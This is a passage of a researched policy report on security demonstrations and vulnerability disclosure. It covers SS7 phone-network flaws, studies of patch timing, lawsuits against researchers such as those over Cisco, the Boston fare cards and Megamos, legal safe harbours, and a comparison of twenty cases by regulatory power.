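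Signaling System 7, or SS7, is a set of messages that phone networks use to connect calls, deliver texts and let customers roam. Engineers designed it in the 1970s for a small group of telephone companies that trusted one another. When a customer arrives abroad, the local network sends her home network a message reporting that it now serves her phone, and the home network routes her calls there. SS7 itself does not verify that such a message is true. Someone with access to the system can therefore ask where a phone is, or send false updates that divert its calls and texts through other equipment. The phone's owner can do nothing about this because the weakness is in the network.

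German researchers had revealed the problem at a conference in 2014, and The Washington Post had reported it, according to Fortune (2016). For *Hacking Your Phone* (2016), CBS News lent an iPhone to Representative Ted Lieu, who has a computer science degree, and gave its number to Karsten Nohl's team in Berlin. The team recorded both sides of his calls, tracked him to the Los Angeles area and logged the number of everyone who called him. Lieu said he had received a call from President Obama on his own phone the year before.

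Several foreign and international carriers had given Nohl legal access to SS7 in return for testing their networks, so the demonstration did not show how easily a criminal could get in. But real attackers had gained access, according to CBS. In 2017, thieves in Germany used SS7 to intercept the text-message codes that protected bank accounts.

CBS did not identify the American network that carried Lieu's calls. Nohl and others told the programme that some US carriers were easier to attack than others, so naming the carriers would have given customers a reason to switch. The industry's trade association assured CBS that all US networks were secure.

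The first official response came the same month, when the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone companies, opened an inquiry. By August, Rep. Ted Lieu was already asking it to hurry, after alleged Russian hackers exposed the phone numbers of 180 members of Congress, according to his office (*Rep. Ted Lieu Calls On FCC To Expedite SS7 Investigation*, 2016). In 2017 an FCC advisory committee described the flaws and recommended protective measures (Security Boulevard, 2024). Carriers were free to ignore the recommendations, though the large ones said they had strengthened their systems.

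In 2024 the FCC asked carriers how well those protections worked. Kevin Briggs, a telecom specialist at CISA, filed a comment saying he had seen reports that someone used SS7 or its 4G equivalent, Diameter, to track one person in the United States in March 2022 and three more that April, according to EFF. The carriers' trade association replied that AT&T, T-Mobile, UScellular and Verizon had not detected such incidents, IT Brew (2024) reported. Both statements could be true, since carriers can report only the attacks they detect.

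CISA had much stronger evidence in its own files. In a report completed for the agency in June 2022, independent experts found that attackers could readily compromise US networks "from anywhere in the world". CISA marked it "For Official Use Only", the same label that had kept engineers from learning about Aurora. Wyden (2025) told the Senate in *Wyden Calls for Release of Unclassified Report on National Security Threats* that CISA had let his staff read the report at its office in 2023 but refused to give Congress copies. The privacy group EPIC requested the report in 2024, sued in 2025 and published a redacted version on 19 November 2026.

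By then, a Chinese hacking group known as Salt Typhoon had broken into at least nine American telecom and broadband companies. Senator Ron Wyden argued that publication in 2022 would have given Congress time to require security standards and prevent the intrusions. This is doubtful. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) cites former officials who said that the hackers used SS7 for some early reconnaissance but not to get into the networks. General security standards might still have blocked the route they used, but Congress had known about SS7 since the broadcast and had not imposed any.

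Even the intrusions did not produce lasting rules, because the FCC later withdrew the safeguards it had adopted in response. In September 2026, senators from both parties proposed voluntary best practices with independent certification (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Senators propose voluntary telecom security framework after Salt Typhoon hacks*).

Britain went further in April 2025, when its regulator, Ofcom, banned phone companies from leasing out "global titles", the addresses that let SS7 messages reach their destination. Surveillance companies had used leased titles to pose as ordinary networks. Existing leases had to end by 22 April 2026, apart from two uses that could continue until October, according to Mobile Europe. The fix is narrow because it closes one way into SS7, but the system will still accept messages from anyone who finds another. The day after the April deadline, *Bad Connection*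 (Miller and Lange, 2026) described two surveillance campaigns that had exploited these systems and linked the campaigns to phone companies' own signalling equipment.

SS7 has no single maker that could send out a patch. Each network has to filter its own traffic without blocking the legitimate messages that let customers roam, and Nohl told CBS that no global authority polices the system. CBS also reported that intelligence agencies used the flaw and did not necessarily want anyone to close it. That would help explain official reluctance, although the programme named no agency that had said so. Encrypted calling apps now give people some protection for their conversations but don't stop a network from revealing where a phone is.

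### Do makers patch faster once a flaw is public?

Press cases cannot show how long the same maker would have taken to fix a flaw if it had been reported privately. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010) estimated how the chance of a patch changed when a flaw became public. They used a large sample of flaws from the early 2000s, compiled mainly from CERT/CC and the security website SecurityFocus.

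Models of this kind work with the hazard rate, the chance that a maker releases a patch today if it has not done so already. In simplified form:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(βD(t) + other factors)

Here h₀(t) is the underlying rate after t days, and D(t) is 0 while the flaw is secret and 1 once it is public. The other factors include the flaw's severity. Arora and colleagues found that disclosure made a patch nearly two and a half times as likely at any given moment. If a maker had a constant 1% chance each day of patching a secret flaw, it would take 69 days to patch half of such flaws. At 2.5% a day, after disclosure, it would take 28 days.

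The blog The Shape of Code (2016), however, used a simpler method, plotting how long publicly and privately disclosed flaws survived, and found no support for the popular belief that publicity speeds repair. This raw comparison is misleading because flaws that go unfixed for longer have more time to leak, so the public group ends up with more of the neglected ones. Finders may also keep the most dangerous flaws private, and makers have good reason to fix those first. The model handles the timing by letting a flaw switch from secret to public partway through, and it can adjust for recorded severity.

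The estimate cannot adjust for everything. If a finder publishes because attackers have started using a flaw, the attacks may hurry the maker more than the publicity does. But finders who publish in frustration choose the slowest makers, which would make disclosure look less effective than it is. The estimate is good evidence that publicity helps, but the exact multiplier is less certain.

Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues (2012), in *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities*, used a similar model and found that vendors also patched faster under legislative pressure. Vendors fixed flaws that exposed or altered data sooner than flaws that could only take a system offline.

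A later analysis by Kenna Security, which sold software for managing vulnerabilities, and the Cyentia Institute was less favourable to publicity. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* reports that the two organisations studied 473 flaws with public exploits and found that releasing an exploit before the patch gave criminals a head start but created no sense of urgency among companies. This conflicts with Arora and colleagues less than it seems to, because announcing a flaw is different from releasing a working attack. The sample also included only exploited flaws, so it would miss any case in which publicity led to a patch before attackers took an interest.

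### Deadlines and faster discovery

A publication deadline relies on the threat of publicity, so customers may never see a headline if the maker meets it. *A walk through Project Zero metrics* (Schoen, 2022) covers 376 flaws that Google's Project Zero team reported under its 90-day deadline from 2019 to 2021. Makers had fixed 351 of them, or 93%. The average repair time fell from about 80 days at the start of that period to 52 in 2021.

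These results are impressive, but the team had no comparison group of makers without a deadline. A report from Google's best-known bug hunters probably gets unusual attention anyway. Average repair times also varied widely, from 25 days for the Linux kernel to 69 for Apple and 83 for Microsoft. Microsoft's figure partly reflects its practice of normally releasing patches once a month.

In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it publishes a product's name and the deadline, but no technical details, within a week of telling the maker about a flaw. The main aim was to alert companies that build the affected software into their own products, since they can also be slow to pass on a patch. The early notice gives the public the information that the GM and SS7 programmes withheld, without giving attackers instructions.

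AI has weakened the case for waiting even 90 days. Keeping a flaw secret until a deadline is safe only if nobody else is likely to find it before then. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in the RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, estimated that outsiders discovered 5.7% of a stockpile of secret flaws within a year. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) put the rate at 15 to 20% for their sample of ordinary software. If discoveries come at a steady rate, these figures imply a chance of roughly 1 to 5% over 90 days, which was a small risk to accept while the maker worked on a fix.

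Those estimates predate AI systems that can search large amounts of code cheaply. In the final of a US government contest in August 2025, automated systems found 54 of 70 planted flaws and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. Several groups running similar models on the same program may well find the same flaw, which is why Project Zero and Anthropic are moving towards 30-day deadlines.

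AI can also speed up writing a patch, but the maker still has to test it and get it to customers. Neither organisation's shorter deadline has taken effect yet, so there is no record of whether makers will keep up. At the speeds makers averaged from 2019 to 2021, only the Linux developers would have met a 30-day limit. But makers may have been pacing their work to the longer deadline, and could move faster under a shorter one.

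### Warning the owners

A patch only protects a system once it is installed. Researchers have been able to study installation through experiments, by warning a random group of owners and comparing them with a group they didn't warn.

Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software that let attackers read passwords and keys from a server's memory, became public in April 2014. About three weeks later, Durumeric and colleagues emailed a group of operators whose servers were still vulnerable. In *The Matter of Heartbleed* (2014), they reported that 39.5% of the notified group patched within about a week, compared with 26.8% of the control group. The emails therefore raised the patch rate by nearly half, even though Heartbleed had already been widely reported, but most of the notified operators still had not patched by then.

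Reaching the right person is often the main difficulty. For *Hey, You Have a Problem* (2016), Stock and colleagues sampled more than 44,000 vulnerable websites and sent 35,832 reports. Only 2,064 (5.8%) are known to have reached someone. About 40% of the owners who read a report fixed the problem, equivalent to roughly 2% of all reports sent. After a month, about three-quarters of the sites were still vulnerable.

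In *You've Got Vulnerability* (2016), Li and colleagues tested different ways of notifying networks about exposed industrial control systems and two other common security problems. Detailed emails sent directly to a network's listed contacts worked best. Messages routed through national response centres were less effective, and reminders did not help. Even with the best approach, most recipients took no action.

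These experiments tested private warnings, so they cannot measure the effect of press coverage. But they suggest that coverage can be a poor way to get equipment repaired because an owner may hear about a flaw without learning that their own machine has it.

### Why the two kinds of evidence seem to conflict

Arora and colleagues found that publicity had a large average effect, while the programmes on GM, SS7 and the Texas drone appear to have achieved very little. The results differ partly because the two kinds of evidence cover different cases. The statistical samples come from vulnerability databases, whose entries nearly always name a product and its maker and typically concern software that the maker can patch and distribute online. They therefore provide little evidence about demonstrations that hide the maker's identity by taping over the logo. A flaw like the one in SS7, with no single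 maker and no patch to date, is hard to include in such a study.

Journalists choose cases differently, looking for dramatic material such as a crashing car or a congressman's private conversation. Physical equipment and national networks provide this more readily than a faulty web server does, but they also tend to be slow to repair. A maker that promptly fixes a privately reported flaw leaves a television producer nothing alarming to film. The famous cases may therefore make publicity look less effective at speeding repairs than it usually is.

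The same effect could even explain both findings. Suppose publicity always multiplies the daily chance of a repair by 2.5. For software with a 1% chance each day, the typical wait falls by about six weeks, as in the example above. If the chance is only one in 10,000, because nobody is responsible or the repair is very expensive, the typical wait falls from 19 years to between seven and eight. Publicity saves far more time in the second case, but the flaw would probably still be there a few years after the broadcast.

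## Lawsuits, threats and arrests against demonstrators

Makers tend to patch a flaw sooner once it is public, so some have gone to court to keep it secret. Four such cases between 2005 and 2013 left enough records to compare. The lawsuits delayed publication by up to two years, but there is little sign that any maker used the extra time to repair the flaw.

### Cisco and the torn-out pages

In 2005, Cisco was the best-known maker of routers, which direct traffic between computer networks. Most engineers believed that the safeguards on Cisco's routers would stop intruders from running their own programs. Michael Lynn, a researcher at Internet Security Systems (ISS), found a way around them and planned to present it on 27 July at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas.

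ISS had paid for the research but withdrew the talk two days beforehand under pressure from Cisco, whose employees tore the printed slides out of the conference books. Lynn resigned and gave the talk anyway. According to eWeek's *Cisco Suit Settled but Debate Rages* (2005), the two companies sued him and the conference for copyright infringement, misuse of trade secrets and breach of contract.

Lynn settled the next day. He accepted a permanent injunction, handed over his materials and promised not to present them again, so no court decided whether the talk had broken the law. His lawyer, Jennifer Granick, said in The Register's *Settlement reached in Cisco flaw dispute* (2005) that Cisco had "a gazillion dollars" and her client was unemployed. The conference's organiser spent more than three months dealing with lawyers before the companies dropped their case against the conference.

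The slides were on several websites within two days of the talk, according to CRN's *Cisco Threatens Web Site That Leaked Exploit Presentation*. ISS's lawyers threatened people who hosted them, including Richard Forno, who said the companies had drawn attention to a talk that few would otherwise have noticed.

Cisco's *Statement on Federal District Court Injunction (Black Hat Presentation)* (2005) says the company objected to how Lynn disclosed the flaw and had offered a safer version of the talk that left out the code. Cisco had patched the flaw in April, according to *Legal threats continue over Lynn presentation slides* (McMillan and McCarthy, 2005), but it did not tell customers about the flaw until it published an advisory on 29 July, two days after the talk (Cisco, 2005).

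The flaw was fairly limited because an attacker had to be on the same local network as the router. Lynn's technique was more important because it could make other flaws in Cisco's software more dangerous, and patching one flaw would not change that. The injunction stopped him from discussing the technique, which was still useful to both defenders and attackers.

### Boston's fare cards

In August 2008, three MIT students, Zack Anderson, RJ Ryan and Alessandro Chiesa, were due to explain at DEF CON how to defeat the fare cards of the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA), which runs Boston's public transport. Their announcement began "Want free subway rides for life?" They met the MBTA on 5 August, took out that line and agreed to write a summary of the flaws. But they would not hand over their presentation, and the MBTA sued on 8 August.

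The transit authority's main claim relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the US anti-hacking law, which forbids sending a program or information that damages a computer. Digital Media Law Project's *Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority v. Anderson* (2014) describes how two judges interpreted the law differently. Judge Douglas Woodlock, on weekend duty, thought giving the talk would count as sending. His restraining order of 9 August barred the students from giving out even "information" that would materially help someone attack the fare system, and they cancelled the talk.

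Ten days later, Judge George O'Toole lifted the order. He thought the law probably covered sending code to a computer, but not describing flaws to an audience. He also refused the MBTA's request for another five months of silence while it improved security.

By then the MBTA had published the slides itself by attaching them to its complaint. The complaint also included the students' report on the flaws, and the two documents together contained enough detail to repeat the attack on the paper tickets, according to The Tech (2008).

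The MBTA dropped its claims against the students in October and began working with them. Fifteen years later, in 2023, four high-school students found that passengers' balances were still stored on the cards instead of in a central database. In GBH's *Four teens hacked the MBTA for free rides* (2023), they said they had worked out the checksum, a number computed from the card's data that lets a reader detect changes. They could then give a card any balance up to about $300. Replacing a whole fare system is expensive, but the MBTA had taken far longer than the five months it originally requested.

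The MBTA treated these students well, which they credited to its new head of information security. But Bobby Rauch, who had copied cards shortly before them, hired a lawyer to deal with the agency because it had sued researchers before.

### Why Dutch and English judges disagreed

Boston's plastic card used the Mifare Classic, a chip made by the Dutch company NXP. In March 2008, a group at Radboud University in Nijmegen led by Bart Jacobs announced that it had broken the chip's security. NXP asked a court in Arnhem to stop the group from publishing its paper. The judge imposed a temporary ban but lifted it on 18 July, and the paper appeared in October as planned.

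Two of the same researchers, Roel Verdult and Flavio Garcia, later studied Megamos Crypto with Baris Ege. This immobiliser lets a car start only if a chip in the key answers a challenge correctly. Volkswagen, which used it in millions of cars, sued in London. On 25 June 2013 the High Court barred the researchers from publishing the secret algorithm that calculates the answer.

Verdult, Garcia and Ege withdrew *Dismantling Megamos Crypto* (2013) and printed only a hash of the text in its place, so that they could later prove what they had written. The full paper came out in August 2015, after a settlement that removed one sentence.

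Both courts had to respect the right to free expression under the European Convention on Human Rights, yet they reached opposite results. How the researchers had obtained the secret was more important. The Radboud group had worked out NXP's algorithm by studying cards and readers, while the Megamos team took theirs from the software of Tango Programmer, a €1,000 tool for making car keys. Mr Justice Birss thought the tool's maker had probably acquired the algorithm improperly and that the researchers should have realised this. That gave Volkswagen a claim for breach of confidence.

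The judges also set different thresholds. The Dutch judge would restrict speech only to prevent an "urgent and obvious threat to society", as quoted in UVA Security Research Group's *NXP Lawsuit* (2008). Birss asked whether the companies were likely to win at a full trial, then weighed academic freedom against the "security of millions of Volkswagen cars". The Dutch court blamed NXP's losses on its decision to sell a flawed chip, according to The Next Web's *Free public transport in Hong Kong, Britain and The Netherlands* (2008). Birss was more concerned with car owners, who had no part in the design.

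The origin of the algorithm probably decided the English case, because the claim for breach of confidence depended on it. But it didn't affect the danger to drivers, since a paper based on an algorithm extracted from the chip itself would have helped thieves just as much. The court heard that a laboratory could do this extraction for about €50,000, and Birss accepted that there were lawful ways to obtain and publish the algorithm.

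Birss was also harsh about the researchers' claim to have followed "responsible disclosure", which he called a "self-justification". They had told the chip's manufacturer, EM, in November 2012, nine months before the planned publication. Volkswagen learned of the paper only in May 2013, though Birss accepted that this was not the researchers' fault. Robert Carolina and Kenneth Paterson, in a critique that barnoldlaw (2013) quotes at length, reply that six months is the usual notice for hardware and that deadlines make companies act. They are right about the custom, but Volkswagen had only three months, which was very little time to deal with a flaw in cars already on the road.

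### What the makers gained from delay

| Case | Main legal ground | Ruling | Delay | How details became public | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco and Lynn, 2005 | Copyright, trade secrets, contract | Permanent injunction, by agreement | None | The talk, then leaked slides | Specific flaw patched before the talk |
| MBTA and MIT students, 2008 | Anti-hacking law | Ten-day ban, then refusal | Talk cancelled | The MBTA's own court filing | Balances still on the cards in 2023 |
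| NXP and Radboud, 2008 | Harm from publication | Ban refused | None to the paper | The paper, on schedule | Card issuers had to replace the chip |
| Volkswagen and Megamos, 2013 | Breach of confidence | Temporary ban pending trial | Two years | The paper, after a settlement | Some settings improved; weak algorithm still in existing cars |

Manufacturers have the strongest case for delaying publication when a product can't be fixed quickly. NXP had sold more than a billion chips, and a software update could not fix them. Its director complained in DutchNews' *Researchers can publish NXP chip exposé* (2008) that the research would be published before the company could take extra security measures. Transport companies needed time to buy new cards and perhaps new readers, and criminals could use the paper in the meantime. Carolina and Paterson accept that researchers may have to wait more than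 six months to publish in extreme cases.

The English injunction was also narrower than its reputation suggests. The researchers could still say that they had obtained the algorithm and that an attack existed, as extracts from the judgment in Princeton CITP's *British Court Blocks Publication of Car Security Paper* show. A shortened paper could have given car owners enough information to decide to buy a steering lock. The researchers had refused to cut even one definition when the suppliers asked, so the two-year wait for the rest of the paper was partly their choice.

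Secrecy helps only if the manufacturer uses the time to fix the flaw and criminals don't already know about it. Anyone could buy Tango Programmer, though extracting the algorithm from it took skill. According to the published paper, as quoted by SOLV (2015), the manufacturer took measures against attacks on badly configured chips. These weaknesses were not in dispute in court. In August 2015 The Next Web (2015) still described the problem as unfixed. That month, four in ten car thefts in London involved electronic hacking, according to The Independent's *Car-hacking scandal*. It is unclear how many of the thieves used this flaw, but withholding the paper had not stopped electronic car theft.

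### An arrest in India and threats over voting machines

Police from Mumbai arrested Hari Prasad at his home in Hyderabad in August 2010, four months after he and his colleagues had published their study of India's voting machines. The police believed the voting machine used in the study was stolen and asked who had supplied it. Prasad refused to name the source and spent a week in custody. The magistrate who granted him bail saw no sign of a dishonest motive.

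Prasad had first tried to get official access. In 2009 the Election Commission invited him to examine its machines, then stopped the examination over the manufacturer's intellectual property. After that, the only practical way to test a machine was to get one from an unofficial source. Prasad's arrest gave other officials reason to fear lending machines to researchers.

In 2008, officials in Union County, New Jersey, found inconsistent totals on voting machines made by Sequoia and planned to send one to Princeton University for analysis. Sequoia warned the researchers that it had hired lawyers to stop any unauthorised analysis, and the county dropped the plan. Princeton's Andrew Appel was able to examine the model only because a court ordered access in a separate lawsuit. His team reported that October that someone could install vote-stealing software in about seven minutes.

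After Ion Sancho allowed the memory-card test in Leon County, Florida, the three main suppliers refused to sell him new machines. Neither this refusal nor Sequoia's warning required a court to find wrongdoing. St. Jude did sue over the report on its heart implants, but the suit ended without a ruling on the main claim.

### How much research do threats prevent?

Famous lawsuits are a poor guide to how well legal threats deter researchers, because an effective threat may stop the work before a talk is even planned. In *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research*, Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues (2017) tried to measure manufacturers' attitudes directly. Two academics and two independent researchers asked 75 companies for permission to test the security of one of their consumer products, such as a printer, a drone or a smart home device. They varied the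 wording of the requests, including whether they mentioned copyright law.

Only 30 companies, or 40%, responded. Some gave permission, but most were unwilling to give up their legal options and either refused to discuss permission or attached significant restrictions to it. Companies also treated academics and independent researchers significantly differently. Because emails might have gone astray, the team sent letters by courier to the top lawyers of companies that had not replied. Refusing permission leaves the researcher at legal risk, even if the company has not threatened to sue.

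Three experts agreed to take part in the experiment and then withdrew, two of them because they feared retaliation from companies they or their staff worked with. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues also surveyed more than 100 researchers, and almost a quarter had faced legal threats or action over their work.

In 2016, a group convened by the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency ran a larger US survey, which 414 researchers answered. About 92% said they generally used some form of coordinated disclosure, but 60% cited the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a maker. After Lynn's settlement, the researcher Marc Maiffret had predicted that people would stop reporting flaws to Cisco. The survey suggests that he had identified a real problem, and that makers who threaten researchers may lose the private warnings they say they want.

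Both surveys relied on volunteers, and people with bad experiences may have been more likely to answer. Respondents who said they might avoid a company also may not have done so. Interviews provide better evidence about behaviour. Pisaniello, Park and Thomas (2026), in *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research*, describe a study of dozens of researchers in the United States and Britain, some of whom had abandoned projects or kept their findings secret. One had built up a private stock of unreported flaws and turned down a stranger's offer to buy it for a large sum.

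The people interviewed named contract law as a risk far more often than anti-hacking law, because the terms of service for many products forbid the tests they need to do. Lawyers said that replying to a company was sometimes enough to make it back down, but many independent researchers have no university or employer to pay for a lawyer.

The studies are good evidence that legal threats stop some research, but they cannot show how many fixes this prevents, because nobody can count the flaws that researchers would have found in products they decided not to examine.

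### Legal protection from 2015 to 2026

US copyright law, with narrow exceptions, forbids bypassing the digital locks on software, even on a device you own. In October 2015, the Librarian of Congress added an exemption for good-faith security research on consumer devices (including voting machines), cars and implanted medical devices. Most of the exemption took effect a year later. Revisions in 2018 and 2021 removed the limits on device type and the condition that the research break no other law.

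The exemption needs renewal every three years. It was renewed in 2024, but a separate proposed exemption for testing generative AI for bias and similar faults was rejected.

In May 2022, the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring anti-hacking charges over good-faith security research. To qualify, researchers must try to avoid harming anyone and use the results mainly to improve security. The policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop companies from suing, and the department can withdraw it. None of the four makers in the table needed a prosecutor to act against demonstrators, and neither the policy nor the copyright exemption would have blocked Cisco's contract claim.

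Some European countries have gone further by changing their criminal law. Since 2023, Belgium has protected researchers who look for flaws without the owner's permission, provided they act without fraudulent intent, do no more than necessary and report promptly to the owner and the national cybersecurity centre. They may not publish without the centre's consent. The law makes private reporting much safer, but researchers can no longer set their own deadline for publishing. Portugal added its own exemption in December 2025. Among other conditions, once a flaw is fixed, researchers must promptly delete any data they obtained.

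In December 2025 Britain's security minister said only that the government was considering a legal defence for researchers under the Computer Misuse Act 1990. Pisaniello and colleagues still listed the act among researchers' main legal worries in July 2026. A defence to criminal charges would not have helped the Megamos researchers, because Volkswagen sued them for breach of confidence.

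## Power to order a fix, and a fix to order: the cases compared

Researchers who win the right to publish still cannot force anyone to fix the product. One explanation for the mixed results so far is that a demonstration leads to action only when someone can order a fix and a fix exists. For the Jeep, a regulator could order a fix and a patch existed, while civil GPS had neither. Several other cases fit this explanation less well.

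### What each authority can order

Vehicle law gives NHTSA strong powers but a slow process for using them. Under the U.S. Code, it must tell the maker of its initial decision that a defect exists, publish a notice and hear arguments from the maker and anyone else interested. Only then can it make a final decision and order a remedy. FCA US filed the Jeep recall before NHTSA had taken any of these steps. According to *Fiat Chrysler recalls 1.4M vehicles to prevent hacking* (Krisher, 2015), the company first said it would contact the owners of 471,000 vehicles, then raised the number to 1.4 million at the regulators' urging. The company's chronology describes a plan to write to all affected owners, so it is unclear how much NHTSA enlarged the plan.

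The law's definition of a defect covers performance, construction, components and materials. It doesn't mention hacking, so a maker could argue that a car has no defect if it works perfectly until a criminal attacks it. NHTSA (2016) rejected that argument in draft guidance eight months after the Jeep recall. The draft relied on a 1977 court ruling that even an "exceedingly small" number of injuries was unreasonable in a case about General Motors carburettors that could cause engine fires. If an intruder could reach the brakes or steering remotely, NHTSA might require a recall without waiting for an attack. It would consider how long ago someone had discovered the flaw, how much skill and equipment an attacker needed, how long the opportunity lasted, and whether knowledge of the system was public. Because of that last factor, a demonstrator who publishes her methods probably strengthens the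 case for a recall. In the final version, NHTSA (2016) left cybersecurity for later guidance but insisted that it had authority over it.

The FDA can order a recall if it finds a reasonable probability that a device will cause serious harm or death. It must first order the maker to stop distributing the device and must offer the maker a hearing. GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025) found that the FDA had used this power four times since 1990, and not at all since 1992. Makers carried out all 3,934 device recalls in fiscal years 2020 to 2024 voluntarily, and the FDA formally requested only one of them. The FDA can recommend changes to a maker's recall plan but cannot impose them. Makers may cooperate because they know an order could follow, in which case the power works without being used. But the threat may be weak against a maker that is prepared to refuse.

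The FDA's newer power to refuse an insecure device is easier to use because the 2022 law ties security to the safety and effectiveness that a maker must show before selling the device, as Morgan Lewis' *From Vulnerability to Violation* (2025) explains.

FERC has much less power over the grid, because it cannot write or amend standards itself and utilities vote on them first. When NERC tried to use its emergency procedure to make 25 measures on remote access mandatory, the utilities rejected every one, according to a 2013 report from the Office of Ed Markey. In 2010 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give FERC the missing authority, but the Senate did not act on it. More than six years after the Aurora test, NERC had still not proposed a standard aimed directly at the flaw.

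Election officials can decertify a voting machine but cannot order its repair. No regulator had even that much power over websites or civil GPS.

### Twenty cases side by side

In the table, a "substitute" means something users could switch to, such as paper ballots or another pump. "Action" means a repair, replacement or restriction, not just advice or a hearing. The costs are rough judgements. The table leaves out the Cisco, Boston, NXP and Volkswagen disputes because litigation affected what the public saw.

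| Case | Identifiable maker | Authority able to compel | Fix available on the day | Cost of fix | Harm visible to a layman | Action within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diebold touchscreen, Georgia, 2006 | Yes | Yes | Substitute | High | Yes | No |
| Dutch voting machines, 2006 | Yes | Yes | Substitute | Medium | Yes | Yes |
| Aurora generator, 2007 | No | No | Partial | Medium | Yes | Partly |
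| California voting machines, 2007 | Yes | Yes | Substitute | Medium | Partly | Yes |
| Defibrillator, 2008 | Yes | Yes | None | High | Partly | No |
| Forged web certificate, 2008 | Yes | No | Patch | Low | No | Yes |
| General Motors car, 2010 | Yes | Yes | None | High | Not until 2012 | Partly |
| Indian voting machines, 2010 | Yes | Yes | Substitute | High | Yes | No |
| Firesheep, 2010 | No, many sites | No | Patch | Medium | Yes | Partly |
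| Insulin pumps on stage, 2011 | Yes | Yes | No patch | High | Yes | No |
| GPS spoofing, 2012 | No | No | None | High | Yes | No |
| Ford and Toyota, by cable, 2013 | Yes | Yes | Not known | Not known | Yes | No |
| Jeep, 2015 | Yes | Yes | Patch | Low | Yes | Yes |
| Symbiq drug pump, 2015 | Yes | Yes | Substitute | Medium | No | Yes |
| St. Jude bedside unit, 2016 | Yes | Yes | None | Low | No | Yes |
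| SS7 phone network, 2016 | No | Partly | Partial | Medium | Yes | No |
| Virginia voting machines, 2017 | Yes | Yes | Substitute | Medium | Yes | Yes |
| Medtronic programmer, 2018 | Yes | Yes | Substitute | Low | Partly | Yes |
| Insulin pump app, 2019 | Yes | Yes | Substitute | Medium | Yes, to officials | Yes |
| Dominion touchscreen, Georgia, 2021 | Yes | Yes | Substitute | Medium | No | No |

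Ten cases had both an authority able to compel a fix and a patch or substitute ready, and seven of them led to action within a year. Only two of the other ten did. If the cases were independent, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time. But they are not independent, since Medtronic's insulin pumps appear twice. Anyone scoring the cases also already knows how they ended, which could bias the scoring. The claim that cases with both conditions are more likely to lead to action within a year is therefore a reasonable rule of thumb with important exceptions.

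VeriSign dealt with the forged certificate in hours, which is the clearest case of action without a regulator. Firesheep is a weaker example, because Facebook and Twitter were slow to make encryption the default. Browser makers had much of the power on the web that a regulator might have, so a private company can compel a repair if it controls something that the maker of the flawed product needs.

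India and Georgia had the authority to order a fix and had a substitute, but neither acted within a year, probably in part because their own officials had helped design the machines or had chosen them.

The General Motors case is only a partial exception. The company had no patch it could deliver, so one of the two conditions, a fix to order, was missing. NHTSA also may not have known which car was affected.

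The insulin pump recall is harder to explain. Medtronic recalled the pumps in 2019 without a patch, because patients could exchange them for newer models. If an exchange counts as a fix, the recall fits the rule. But users can replace almost any product at some price, so the rule would then depend on whether a fix is affordable rather than whether one exists.

The cost of the fix separates the cases well. Action followed within a year in all four cases with a low-cost fix, five of the nine with a medium-cost fix and none of the six with a high-cost fix. This pattern is partly circular, because a fix that nobody paid for tends to look expensive afterwards. Still, the same regulator and maker dealt with the insulin pumps in both 2011 and 2019, so legal power cannot explain why only the second demonstration led to a recall.

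### Rules and advice for the same utilities

The best numerical evidence on compulsion comes from the electricity grid. In January 2013, Representatives Edward Markey and Henry Waxman sent fifteen questions to more than 150 utilities and federal power bodies. Some were about Stuxnet, a computer worm that had damaged Iran's nuclear programme by attacking industrial control systems. NERC had recommended twelve measures against it; five had become mandatory and seven remained voluntary. The survey made it possible to compare how utilities responded to rules and to advice about the same threat.

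| Type of utility | Met mandatory Stuxnet measures | Took most or all voluntary Stuxnet measures | Took most or all voluntary Aurora measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor-owned | 41 of 45 (91%) | 4 of 19 (21%) | 7 of 13 (54%) |
| Municipal or cooperative | 25 of 30 (83%) | 4 of 9 (44%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |
| Federal | 8 of 10 (80%) | 5 of 8 (63%) | 5 of 5 (100%) |

More than 60% of those asked sent some reply, including 54 investor-owned companies. Another 20 investor-owned companies, including Consolidated Edison and NextEra, did not reply. Many replies were evasive. Three utilities sent nearly identical text for most of their answers, and others borrowed from their trade associations' letters.

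Far fewer companies answered the question about voluntary measures than the one about mandatory measures, but this cannot explain the whole gap. If the 19 investor-owned companies that answered the voluntary question were among the 45 that answered the mandatory one, 26 companies answered only the mandatory question. Even if all 26 had taken the voluntary measures, the share would be 30 of 45, or 67%, still well below 91%. If none of them had, it would be 9%.

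The measures themselves may explain more of the gap. Utilities vote on mandatory standards, so the five that became mandatory were probably those that most companies already found acceptable. Companies also had good reason not to tell Congress that they were breaking a binding rule, and nobody checked their answers.

Some of the companies outside the 21% also reported taking voluntary measures. Of the 19 that answered, seven said they had taken "some", "several" or those that applied, and six said they had taken none. Markey and Waxman wrote that most utilities answering about voluntary measures had implemented none. Their own figures for Stuxnet contradict this, since only 10 of the 36 respondents across all three groups said they had implemented none. Both men wanted stronger federal powers. Markey had co-sponsored the 2010 bill, and his office's press release criticised recommendations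 that "the industry refuses to make mandatory".

Investor-owned companies were more than twice as likely to report taking most of the voluntary measures against Aurora, which was only a test, as those against Stuxnet, a real weapon. The film of the generator may have helped, but NERC's October 2010 alert also required companies to report their progress every six months until they had finished. An obligation to report may push companies to act even when the measures are optional, though 13 answers are too few to establish this.

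The survey is fairly good evidence that utilities follow rules more often than advice. It cannot show how much of the difference is because rules are mandatory, or whether a demonstration makes a rule more likely.

### The demonstrations nobody remembers

Nine of the twenty cases in the table led to action within a year. The true success rate is probably much lower, because demonstrations that nobody acted on are less likely to be remembered. Nobody knows how much less likely, but if they were a third as likely, the 11 failures in the table would represent 33 for every 9 successes, and the success rate would be about 21% instead of 45%.

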